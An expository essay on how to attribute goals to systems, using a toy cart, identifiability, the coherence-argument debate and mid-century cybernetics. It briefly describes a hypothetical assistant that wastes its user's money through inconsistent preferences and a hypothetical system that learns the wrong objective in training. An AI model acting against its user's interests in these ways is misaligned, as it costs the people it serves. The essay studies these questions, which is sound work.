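# Choosing among competing descriptions of what a system is optimizing

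## The problem and the concepts it needs

Goal attribution means explaining what a system does by naming an end that its behavior serves. Biologists attribute goals when they write that a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched. Machine-learning researchers do it when they infer a robot's objective from its movements. A good attribution summarizes a lot of behavior in a few words and predicts what the system will do in situations nobody has observed yet. But several objectives usually fit the observed behavior equally well, so an observer who wants to call one of them *the* goal needs a way to choose.

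An attribution rule is a procedure for deciding, from evidence, which objective to count as a system's goal. People have proposed many such rules. One takes the goal to be the end state the system reached, and another the states it returns to after a disturbance. Others use the utility its choices reveal, the reward inferred from its behavior, the description that best predicts it, its internal mechanism, or the history that produced it. These rules give different answers even for a system as simple as a toy cart.

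### A cart in a corridor

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. A cart starts in cell 2, and a lamp stands in cell 5. The cart moves right three times, reaches cell 5 and stays there. Four descriptions of what it was doing fit this run without a single error:

- L: be at the lamp.
- F: be in cell 5.
- M: move right three times and stop.
- H: make exactly this history happen.

Distinguishing the descriptions requires changing the setup, because watching the same run again will not separate them. Two easy changes are moving the lamp to cell 0 and starting the cart in cell 0. The table gives the cell where the cart should stop under each description.

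| Description | Original run | Lamp in cell 0, cart starts in cell 2 | Lamp in cell 5, cart starts in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: be at the lamp | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| F: be in cell 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M: right three times, then stop | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| H: exactly this history | 5 | no prediction | no prediction |

Moving the lamp distinguishes L from F and M, but not F from M, because cell 5 is three cells to the right of cell 2. Moving the start distinguishes M from L and F, but not L from F. Both changes are needed to give each of L, F and M its own pair of results.

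H, by contrast, is useless as a forecast. The recorded history includes a start in cell 2 and a lamp in cell 5, so either change makes that history impossible. Every history still available then scores the same under H, so H gives no reason to expect one move over another, and no result could count against it. One can build an objective like H for any run of any system. *Defining optimization*, a wiki entry on the theory of agents, calls such cases "trivial optimization targets". It does not treat them as a serious threat to definitions of optimization, but it expects a good definition to clear them up.

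Psychologists run much the same test on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which psychologists move the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops running to the old location, they take that as evidence that it has a goal and is not just repeating a habit. The old location corresponds to cell 5, and the water corresponds to the lamp.

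The table assumes that the cart detects where the lamp is and can get there. A lamp-seeking cart with a broken sensor might roll to cell 5 even when the lamp is at the other end of the corridor. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that no observer can recover both from behavior alone without further assumptions.

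### The vocabulary, tried on the cart

We have to decide where a system ends before we can ask what its goal is. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of learning from numerical rewards), treats everything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent. In the cart example, the system is therefore the controller. Its inputs are the cart's cell and the lamp's cell, and its outputs are "left", "right" and "stay". The wheels, the corridor and the lamp belong to the environment, and a push against an end wall leaves the cart where it is. The chapter allows other boundaries for other purposes, so the answer to "what is its goal?" depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary.

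A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one actual run. With the lamp in cell 5 throughout, an example is cell 2, right, cell 3, right, cell 4, right, cell 5, stay, and so on. The textbook chapter also includes rewards in the sequence because a learner receives them, but an outside observer of the cart doesn't see any rewards.

A *policy* is what the system would do in every situation, including those that never arose. Under M, a cart in cell 3 should move on if it started in cell 2 and stop if it started in cell 0. The cell alone doesn't determine the action, so the state must also include the number of steps taken so far. The textbook chapter treats the *Markov property* (the future depends on the past only through the present state) as a restriction on the state, which must include whatever from the past makes a difference later.

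Counting steps as 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more" gives 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 states. The observed run passes through four of them and leaves the action in the other 192 open. With three possible actions in each state, 3^192 deterministic policies agree with the run, a number with 92 digits. Most of those policies are nonsensical and nobody would propose them, but the run alone does not exclude them.

An *objective* is any function or ranking that scores outcomes, states or histories. L and F score states, while M and H score whole histories. Objectives are easy to construct. From here on, a *goal* is an objective that an observer has good grounds for attributing to the system. The debate is over what those grounds are.

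One common kind of objective is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. The system combines these numbers with its beliefs to compute expected utilities. Suppose ending at the lamp is worth 1 to the cart, ending anywhere else is worth 0, and the controller puts a probability of 0.8 on the lamp being in cell 5 and 0.2 on its being in cell 0. Going to cell 5 then has an expected utility of 0.8, and going to cell 0 has 0.2. If the two outcomes are worth 37 and 7 instead, the expected utilities become 31 and 13, and the controller still chooses cell 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Levine sets out, generalizes this. If preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency axioms, some utility function represents them, and it is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, so the number given to a single outcome has no meaning by itself.

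A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the system's objective is the sum of these numbers over time. It is usually part of a *Markov decision process*, a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the cart, the action "right" raises its cell number by one with probability 1, except at the wall. A slipping wheel might lower that probability to 0.9.

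The sum normally includes a *discount factor* γ, a number below one. Each step's reward is multiplied by γ one more time than the previous step's, so the total is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. If the cart receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 5 and γ is 0.9, going straight there from cell 2 earns the first reward on the third step and is worth 8.1 in total. Waiting one step first reduces the total to 7.29. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets γ in terms of survival, with 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the agent drops permanently into a state with no reward. At γ = 0.9 that chance is one in ten, so delay lowers the cart's expected reward.

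The discount factor is easy to overlook, but it can change where the cart goes even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose cell 1 also gives a reward of 0.85 per step. With γ at 0.9, settling in cell 1 is worth 8.5 and going to cell 5 is still worth 8.1, so the best policy turns left. With γ at 0.95, the totals are 17 and 18.05, so the best policy turns right. An observer therefore needs to specify a discount factor as well as a reward function to predict what the cart will do.

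Reinforcement learning often assumes the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of some numerical signal. Abel and Ho report proofs that this holds only under certain conditions. For some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable, no reward function that depends only on the present state can separate the two groups. In the cart example, if the state is only a pair of cells, no reward can make moving on strictly better in cell 3 for a cart that came from cell 2 and stopping strictly better for one that came from cell 0, because the future rewards from cell 3 are the same for both. Adding the step count to the state fixes this, so the choice of state description affects which objectives can be considered at all.

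The last term is *identifiable*. An objective is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Objectives that such data cannot tell apart form an *equivalence class*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines these classes by treating a source of data as a function from an objective to what an observer would see. Two objectives belong to the same class if the function gives the same output for both. When the data consist of runs from cell 2 with the lamp in cell 5, L, F, M and H all give the same output, so repeating those runs cannot distinguish them. Runs with the lamp in cell 0 are a different source of data, and adding them separates L from the other three. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two reward functions produce the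 same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator that uses those data alone can distinguish them, however sophisticated it is.

### What "its goal" may mean

Attribution rules disagree partly over evidence and partly over what "goal" means. A slightly more complicated cart illustrates this. Its owner bought it to stand in cell 5 and monitor a leaking pipe. The builder hung a lamp there and wrote a controller that estimates the lamp's position, compares the possible moves and picks those that bring the cart closest to the lamp. Then the light sensor jammed on its first reading, and its output has indicated ever since that the lamp is three cells to the right of the starting point.

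M is the best description for someone who only wants to predict where this cart will go next. The cart will roll three cells to the right wherever the lamp is, so from cell 0 it will stop in cell 3. However, the controller uses L as the objective in its calculations, and the owner judges the cart by F. With the lamp in cell 0, the cart still stops beside the pipe, so it succeeds by the owner's standard even though it misses its controller's target by five cells.

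A system's "goal" may mean the description that best predicts what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this meaning, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In the paper's running example, cheese is placed to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse counts as directed at the cheese to the extent that assuming it is after the cheese predicts which way it turns. This approach doesn't guarantee that one description will predict best. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) explicitly allows that a system may have several consistent interpretations as an agent with a goal.

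"Its goal" may also mean the thing inside the system that causes the behavior. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. By this definition, the cart with the jammed sensor is an optimizer and a cart that plays back a fixed list of commands ("right, right, right, stay") is not, even though the two behave identically in every run in the table. Finding a cart's goal in this sense therefore requires examining how it works inside.

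Can two systems differ in their goals if no observer can detect the difference? Biologists and philosophers debated a version of this question in the last century. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so judgments about goals must come from something else, and he looked for a definition in terms of behavior. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the objection weak because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. That seems right, but it shows only that Mayr's position remains a possible meaning of "goal", not that it is the one an observer needs.

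The remaining meaning is the standard by which the system succeeds or fails. Hubinger and colleagues call what a system has been optimized to do its "purpose" and distinguish it from what the system itself optimizes for. The nearest counterpart in biology is function, and Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which function and goal differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright took the goal to be constant light, which can be tested with artificial lamps, and the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but agrees that the movement responds to light while its benefit came from something correlated with light.

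### Why the choice matters

If the lamp were permanently bolted to cell 5, nobody would need to choose between L and F. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless when every objective that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use. Ambiguity becomes a problem when circumstances change, because candidates that imply the same past behavior can imply different future behavior.

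Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical system trained on mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the system would go to a door if it had learned the first objective and to a red object if it had learned the second. It may navigate well in either case.

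Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, meet the same difficulty in engineering. For example, an expert's demonstrations may come from a simulator, while the robot has to work in the real world. Many reward functions explain the demonstrations, and they recommend different policies in the new setting. Some methods pick any reward that fits, which often generalizes badly. Others guard against the worst candidate and can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer a kind of average over the candidates. That may well be sensible for someone who has to deploy a robot before the question is settled, but averaging L and F would not show which of them the cart was following.

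Even if the cart follows the lamp to cell 0, the two changes in the table don't show whether it would follow a different lamp, a candle, or the warmth with the light switched off. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the same kind of question about whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or whatever stops hunger. It concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits the system. Even if that conclusion is too strong, each new test rules out some descriptions and leaves finer distinctions among the rest, so an attribution rule has to specify which distinctions are worth drawing as well as which descriptions the evidence has excluded.

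## Why some objective always fits

However many tests an observer runs on the cart, at least one objective will survive them all, because the observer can build it out of the results. H was a crude example made from a single run. A more thorough version starts from the system's whole policy:

1. List every history the system could face, a history being everything it has sensed and done so far.
2. Next to each history, write the action the system would take.
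3. At every step, give 1 point if the system takes the listed action and 0 if it does anything else.

The system collects every available point, so it perfectly maximizes this objective. On the original run, the cart's first four actions are right, right, right and stay, which score 4 out of 4. With three possible actions, there are 80 other four-step sequences, and none scores more than 3.

The recipe must change when actions affect how long a run lasts. Suppose the cart's policy is to move right from every cell, and someone switches it off when it reaches cell 5. Starting from cell 2, it earns 3 points. If it first moved left, it would earn nothing for that move but then make four correct ones, for a total of 4. Giving 0 for every step after the first wrong action fixes this, because the detour then earns nothing.

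The same idea applies beyond carts. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends it to every object in the universe, each of which maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others. But an observer has to know what the system does before writing down such an objective, so the objective provides no new information. One proposed solution is to penalize objectives that require long descriptions.

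### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put this construction at the center of a dispute about *coherence arguments*, which say that a rational agent must act as if it maximized expected utility. The usual illustration is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. After three swaps, this person has the same fruit they started with and is three cents poorer. An agent that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms avoids such losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that sufficiently optimized agents will therefore appear coherent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that optimization penalizes sure losses and so tends to eliminate agents that suffer them.

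Shah objected to a further step that readers often took, from "a superintelligent AI will look like a utility maximizer" to "a superintelligent AI will pursue goals, probably dangerous ones". A robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator just twitches, yet some utility function gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, so the robot counts as a utility maximizer. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, because it isn't trying to get anything. But it also doesn't seem to have a goal in any ordinary sense, so counting as a utility maximizer cannot show that a system has a goal.

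AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this holds for any definition of goal-directed behavior that doesn't cover all behavior. Shah does not conclude that AI systems will lack goals. People may well build systems that care about outcomes, but that claim about people and engineering doesn't follow from the theorem.

### A theorem about deterministic systems

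McGregor, timorl and Virgo explain a stronger result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and prove it in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Shah's construction varies only the objective, while theirs also varies the system's surroundings. They use an imagined environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. On each step, the environment may also signal success, but the system can't see the signal. On this description, the system's goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success.

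The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" about its surroundings, and it need not resemble the real one. Each pair therefore attributes both a belief and a goal to the system. A sensible pair for the lamp-seeking cart would combine a corridor much like the real one with some chance of success on every step the cart spends at the lamp.

Every policy is optimal for some pair, because if success never comes whatever the system does, all policies tie for best. A pair is more informative when only one policy is optimal for it, because anyone who knows the pair then knows exactly what the system will do. According to the theorem, a policy is uniquely optimal for some pair exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

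A random policy is never the only best policy, because its success rate is an average of the success rates of the policies it mixes. Suppose a cart flips a fair coin in cell 3 to decide whether to go on or stay. If going on succeeds with probability 0.9 and staying with probability 0.7, the cart succeeds with probability 0.8, so always going on would be better. If both succeed with probability 0.8, then going on, staying and flipping the coin all tie.

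For deterministic policies, the proof constructs an environment and a success condition to fit the given policy. Sensor readings are uniformly random. As long as the system has followed the policy exactly, each step succeeds with probability 3/4, but after a single deviation no later step can succeed. The original policy is certain to succeed eventually, since its chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, in which case it never succeeds.

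That risk can be tiny, but any risk above zero is enough to break the tie. The cart's reading is a pair of cells, so there are 49 possible readings. A rival might depart from the policy only at its fourth action, and only after one particular sequence of three readings. It fails if those readings come up and none of the first four steps brings success, which has a probability of (1/49)³ × (1/4)⁴, or about one in 30 million.

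This pair is absurd as an account of the cart, because it has the cart believing that its position readings are noise and that one wrong move would ruin everything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo agree, and in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* they suspect that explaining a real agent this way will "rarely if ever be fruitful". They also say that their framework so far has no way to tell better attributions from worse ones. Still, the theorem shows that, with no limit on the pairs, determinism is the only detectable mark shared by the behavior of all systems that are optimal for some goal. A robot that twitches according to a fixed list of numbers has this mark and one that twitches according to real noise lacks it, so determinism is unlikely to be the difference an observer is looking for.

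A system with limited memory may need to act randomly to best achieve its goal, so even determinism no longer distinguishes systems that have goals. The companion paper adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to take the second of many identical exits but can't remember passing the first. The driver fails by always exiting, which means leaving too early, or by never exiting. A driver who exits with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Flipping a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory. An observer needs to know what a system can remember before treating randomness as a sign that it has no goal.

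### What gives an objective something to exclude

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if the utility function scores trajectories or action histories. Levine nonetheless defines utility over whole trajectories, which is convenient for general theory. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines it over final outcomes, which has consequences for the cart.

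Suppose the cart follows M, the lamp stays in cell 5, and the objective depends only on the cell where the cart stops. When the cart starts in cell 2, it stops in cell 5 although it could have stopped in cell 3, so cell 5 must be worth at least as much as cell 3. When it starts in cell 0, it stops in cell 3 although it could have gone on to cell 5, so cell 3 must be worth at least as much as cell 5, and the two must be worth exactly the same. An observer who refuses to explain behavior by exact ties has to reject every objective of this kind for M, but can easily find one that fits L or F.

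The condition about ties matters because an objective that values all outcomes equally fits any behavior. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives such uniform functions probability zero. That alone would not exclude M's case, because M also perfectly serves the non-uniform objective "be anywhere from cell 3 to cell 6". Drawing each cell's value separately from a continuous distribution would exclude it, since any exact tie then has probability zero. An objective is informative about a system only if the system could have done worse by it. Rajcic and Søgaard give a more extreme example of an uninformative objective, a stone that "craves" cheese. The stone can't move, so random behavior would look the same as optimal behavior.

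Scoring only states leaves out some goals that depend on history. Richard Ngo, who broadly sides with Shah, raises this objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and a single snapshot of the world may not show whether that has happened. The cart's equivalent is a patrol that must visit cell 0 before going to the lamp, because seeing the cart in cell 5 doesn't reveal where it has been. We could add a record of past visits to the state, but every such addition puts some history back into the state. Ngo also points out that nothing ever returns to quite the same state, if only because its memories have changed. The line between states and histories then depends on which differences the observer decides to ignore. Ngo later came to doubt the post's two definitions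 of coherence but still supported its overall argument.

An objective must also stay fixed over time to rule out much behavior. Ngo gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Similarly, suppose the cart uses one unit of charge to go from cell 2 to cell 5 and another to go back. If its objective can change between trips, the objective could be to reach cell 5 and then to reach cell 2. If the objective is fixed and scores only the cell and the remaining charge, the outward trip implies that cell 5 with one unit less charge scores higher than cell 2 with the starting charge. The return trip implies that cell 2 with two units less scores higher still. The objective must therefore score cell 2 higher with two units less charge than with the starting charge.

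This is a contradiction only if we assume that more charge is better. To show that a system is wasting resources, we have to say what counts as a resource. The axioms also don't guarantee that preferences are permanent, because they constrain preferences only at a single moment. One reply is that an agent that foresees its own change of mind could bargain with its later self and act on a merged objective, but this is an additional argument and applies only to agents with that much foresight.

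Assuming convenient beliefs can also make a bad explanation fit. As with the broken sensor, L still fits a cart that rolls to cell 5 while the lamp is in cell 0, as long as the cart believes the lamp is probably in cell 5. An observer who has established that the cart assigns a probability of 0.8 to cell 0 and 0.2 to cell 5 can reject L. Ngo notes that for any finite stretch of behavior, some pathological prior would justify it, and that nobody agrees on what makes a prior "reasonable". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* draws the same contrast with inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behavior, which generally takes the environment as given, so the made-to-order environment is unavailable. However, knowing the beliefs alone does not rule out the 1-and-0 construction, which doesn't depend on them.

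That leaves data on the full policy, which includes what the cart would do from starting points and with lamp positions that never occurred. In a later exchange, Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous for an observer who knows this counterfactual behavior. Shah thought this changed little, because the disputed argument describes an AI system only as intelligent, and that isn't enough to infer what the system would do in other situations.

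I think that is right about the original argument, but the concession needs a condition. The 1-and-0 construction and the theorem both start from the full policy, and both still produce an objective. Counterfactual behavior excludes something only when the observer has also limited the objectives allowed. M is an example of how the two work together. Its run from cell 2 is compatible with valuing cell 5 most, and its run from cell 0 with valuing cell 3 most, but no single ranking of cells without ties allows both.

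### Whether coherence still matters

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that training doesn't reward arbitrary histories. A process that grades outcomes will give a low score to a system that runs in circles, even if an observer could invent a preference for circles that explains its behavior. This seems plausible for systems trained that way, but it is a premise about training, which is the kind of addition Shah said the argument needed.

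Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior could be coherent but rejects the conclusion that we can learn nothing about behavior from coherence. An argument can show that some behavior is less likely without showing that it is impossible. Grace also notes that coherence concerns the fit between behavior and the preferences and beliefs that produce it, so a system can look coherent from outside while being in conflict inside. For example, two couples may be sitting in separate parked cars, one happy to stay and the other stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple stops arguing.

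Grace's more practical example is an assistant program that deals with a gym. It offers to buy a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. Its user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. Some objective, such as a fondness for agreeing to things, fits this behavior perfectly. But suppose the program is actually motivated to get its user a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it.

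Grace guesses that an incoherent system would change into something similar but less conflicted. A system that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. If so, repairs of this kind will seldom produce a twitching robot, and they will tend to make systems pursue outcomes more consistently. Grace offers these as hypotheses and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have been under that pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent in well-documented ways.

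Shah and Grace ended up disagreeing less than their titles suggest. Shah accepts that a system that already cares about something, even weakly, may come under pressure to pursue it more consistently, but denies that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. The harder problem for an observer of the cart is that Grace's argument requires preferences that exist apart from behavior. Grace admits that it is unclear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and suggests that it depends on whether the mechanism tends to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. To apply that test to the cart's controller, the observer must choose which outcomes and circumstances to compare, and the 1-and-0 construction works because it leaves those choices open.

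## Whether the end state reached is the goal

An observer who doesn't know which outcomes to compare can use the end-state rule, which is to assume that the system's goal was the last state of its trajectory. The observer then attributes to the system the objective that gives 1 to that state and 0 to every other. For example, if a cart finished in cell 5, the observer would conclude that its goal was to be in cell 5.

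The rule ignores the route, which gives it an advantage over an objective like H. "Be in cell 5" applies to future runs, so those runs can count against it.

### The case for the rule

An observer needs only a recording of a system's behavior to apply the rule that the end state reached is the goal. The observer doesn't have to know what the system believes, how it works inside or what it would have done elsewhere, or trust the people who built it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites a warning from the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a weapon could turn out to be organized to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended. An observer would learn more about such a weapon's goal by watching where it ends up than by reading the designer's plans.

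Treating the end state as the goal is also often right. A rat that finishes a maze at the water was probably after the water, and a woman who crosses town and walks into a bakery was probably going there. Systems that are good at reaching their goals mostly end up at them. But the inference relies on that competence, and the rule includes no test for it.

### Systems that fail

The end state a system reaches may not be its goal, because systems can fail. A rule that equates the two implies that a checkmated chess player was trying to lose, and that a missile that missed a tank and landed in a field was aiming at the field. It also implies that both chess players had the same goal, since they finish with the same position on the board, which makes it hard to explain why they spent forty moves obstructing each other.

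Behavior can be directed at a goal it never reaches. Tugby calls the difficulty of accounting for such behavior the problem of failure. It affects many theories that define goals by patterns of behavior, which the philosopher Lowell Nissen called "trial and success" theories because they leave no room for such cases. The rule that the end state reached is the goal is an extreme example, since it uses a single trial and counts whatever happened as success.

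Taking the most common end state over many runs would correct for occasional bad luck but not for systematic failure. Tugby discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark and only wounds its prey. The usual result is a wounded animal, but the bird is hunting to kill. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, makes the more general point that behavioral tests would assign the wrong goal to malfunctioning systems. If a thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too low and the dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermostat will keep the room at 23, and an observer who goes by results will report a goal of 23.

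Under the end-state rule, the thermostat's goal is 23 degrees because that is the temperature the room reached. That figure is fine for predicting the room's temperature, but someone repairing the thermostat needs to compare it with a target of 20, and the rule provides no target apart from the result. The rule can't be used to judge success, because no system can fail if its goal is whatever happened.

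### One end state, many descriptions

Even when the cart succeeds, its end state fits many objectives. It stops in cell 5, at the lamp, three cells from where it started and one cell from the right-hand wall. If we count only objectives defined by a set of acceptable final cells, the corridor's seven cells give 128 possible sets, 64 of which contain cell 5. Leaving out the set of all seven cells, which excludes nothing, there are 63 candidates, including "cell 5 or 6" and "any odd-numbered cell".

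Choosing the narrowest description does not solve the problem, because which description is narrowest depends on what the observer records. If a state is just the cart's cell, the narrowest description is F. If the observer also records the lamp's cell, there are 49 possible states, each a pair of cells. Seven of them fit F, with the cart in cell 5, and seven fit L, with the cart and lamp in the same cell. Only one state fits both, so the narrowest description is "cart in cell 5 and lamp in cell 5", which is neither L nor F. Once someone moves the lamp to cell 0, the cart can no longer reach that state, and this objective is then as useless as H for forecasting.

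We also can't infer a system's second choice from its end state. Of the 5,040 ways to rank seven cells without ties, 720 put cell 5 first. If someone blocks cell 5 with a box, the cart will go to cell 4 under some of these rankings, as close to the lamp as it can get, and back to cell 0 under others.

### When the run ends and what it leaves behind

If the recording stops after two moves, the cart's end state is cell 4. If it continues for a month, the cart may be in a cupboard with a flat battery. An observer could wait for the system to come to rest, but a cart with a flat battery is also at rest, and many systems with goals never settle. Bedau describes how a mammal's kidneys and muscles keep the water content of its blood at about 90%. The level hovers around that figure for as long as the system works, so the last reading is no more significant than any earlier one. If the end state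 were the goal, the goal of a cart that patrols between cell 0 and cell 5 would depend on when the recording stopped.

The problem gets worse over long periods. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, considers ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole range of possible states. Optimization in such a system can only be temporary. The group notes that the laws of physical systems are often ergodic, even though we regularly see what looks like optimization in them. An observer therefore has to look after the system has optimized something and before the result is undone, and it is hard to choose that moment without already having some idea of what the system was optimizing.

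The observer also has to decide which results to count. By the time the cart reaches the lamp, it has drained its battery a little, warmed its motor and left marks on the floor. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in which a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. You don't know how the switch is set, so you force it into the right position. The second law of thermodynamics requires you to put one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps by radiating a photon of waste heat. Physically, the photon is as much a result of your action as the position of the switch. You care about the switch and not the photon, but that is a fact about your preferences, which an attribution rule is supposed to discover.

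If the goal includes every detail of the end state, it is a complete physical state that no later run will reproduce. Leaving out some of those details requires a reason, and the end state doesn't provide one.

### The debate over purpose, 1943 to 1959

Scientists and philosophers argued over a more careful version of the rule in the mid-twentieth century. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the argument to wartime work by Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) then tried to describe purpose in machines and animals by relating outputs to inputs, without reference to internal structure.

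"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines a goal much as the end-state rule does, as "a final condition" in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. But the paper also requires purposeful behavior to be directed to that condition, and it links direction to negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the system does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in itself. A clock isn't, because its orderly movement doesn't lead to any specific final condition, and neither is a gun, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

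The end-state rule treats a lamp-seeking cart that keeps checking its distance from the lamp the same as a cart that plays back "right, right, right, stay," but only the first has feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine similar to the second cart, which is set to hit a luminous object but can't sense light, and they classify its behavior as purposeful but without feedback. They don't explain why its goal is the light rather than the spot where the light happens to be, so the choice between L and F remains open for this machine.

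Rosenblueth and colleagues' theory allows for failure. In another of their examples, a machine steers toward a moving light but turns too far each time. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction in the opposite direction, so the swings grow and the machine misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink from a glass of water. The patient's hand shakes more as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. They say the patient's purpose was not fulfilled, which makes sense only if the goal differs from the final condition the patient reached. The end-state rule would imply that the patient's purpose was to spill the water.

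The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked almost every part of this account. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that under the account's definition of behavior, a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. He also pointed out that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and that two things are ordinarily called correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. That is a serious problem for a definition based on final conditions, because everything that stops is in some relationship to its surroundings. A rock at the foot of a hill, for example, has reached a definite position with respect to the hill. Another of Taylor's examples, discussed in Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), is a pendulum that returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Taylor also doubted that an observer could identify the goal of an inanimate process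 without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper, including the statement that a system may reach a final condition. *Teleology* credits their reply with two ideas that later writers developed. The first is that an observer can test a supposed goal by putting the system in different situations and seeing whether it changes its behavior to reach that goal. The second is that systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. *The Things We Do* quotes the reply's example of a car that follows a man to run him down, with either a person or a mechanism steering it. A method that considers only inputs and outputs has to treat the two cars alike if they respond in the same way whenever the man dodges.

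The car example also shows how little the argument still relied on end states. The man can infer the car's goal from the way it turns when he turns, well before it hits him, and he would be right even if he escaped. Taylor was not persuaded and preferred to analyze purpose in terms of beliefs and desires, including tacit ones. Taylor observed that people don't have to watch their own behavior to find out what they are trying to do.

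The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of unreached goals in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and a later book. In Scheffler's best-known example, as Tugby retells it, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The 1943 definition requires a correlation with another object, but if the hole is empty, there may be no mouse to correlate with. The observer sees only a crouching cat, which could be waiting for a mouse or a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

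An obvious repair is to consider what would have happened instead of what did, so that the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would equally have gone for a bowl of cream, although it wasn't waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the test misses a goal the cat does have. If the cat's owner offered it salmon just as a mouse appeared, it would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Such interference is hard to rule out, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and "the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it" is trivially true.

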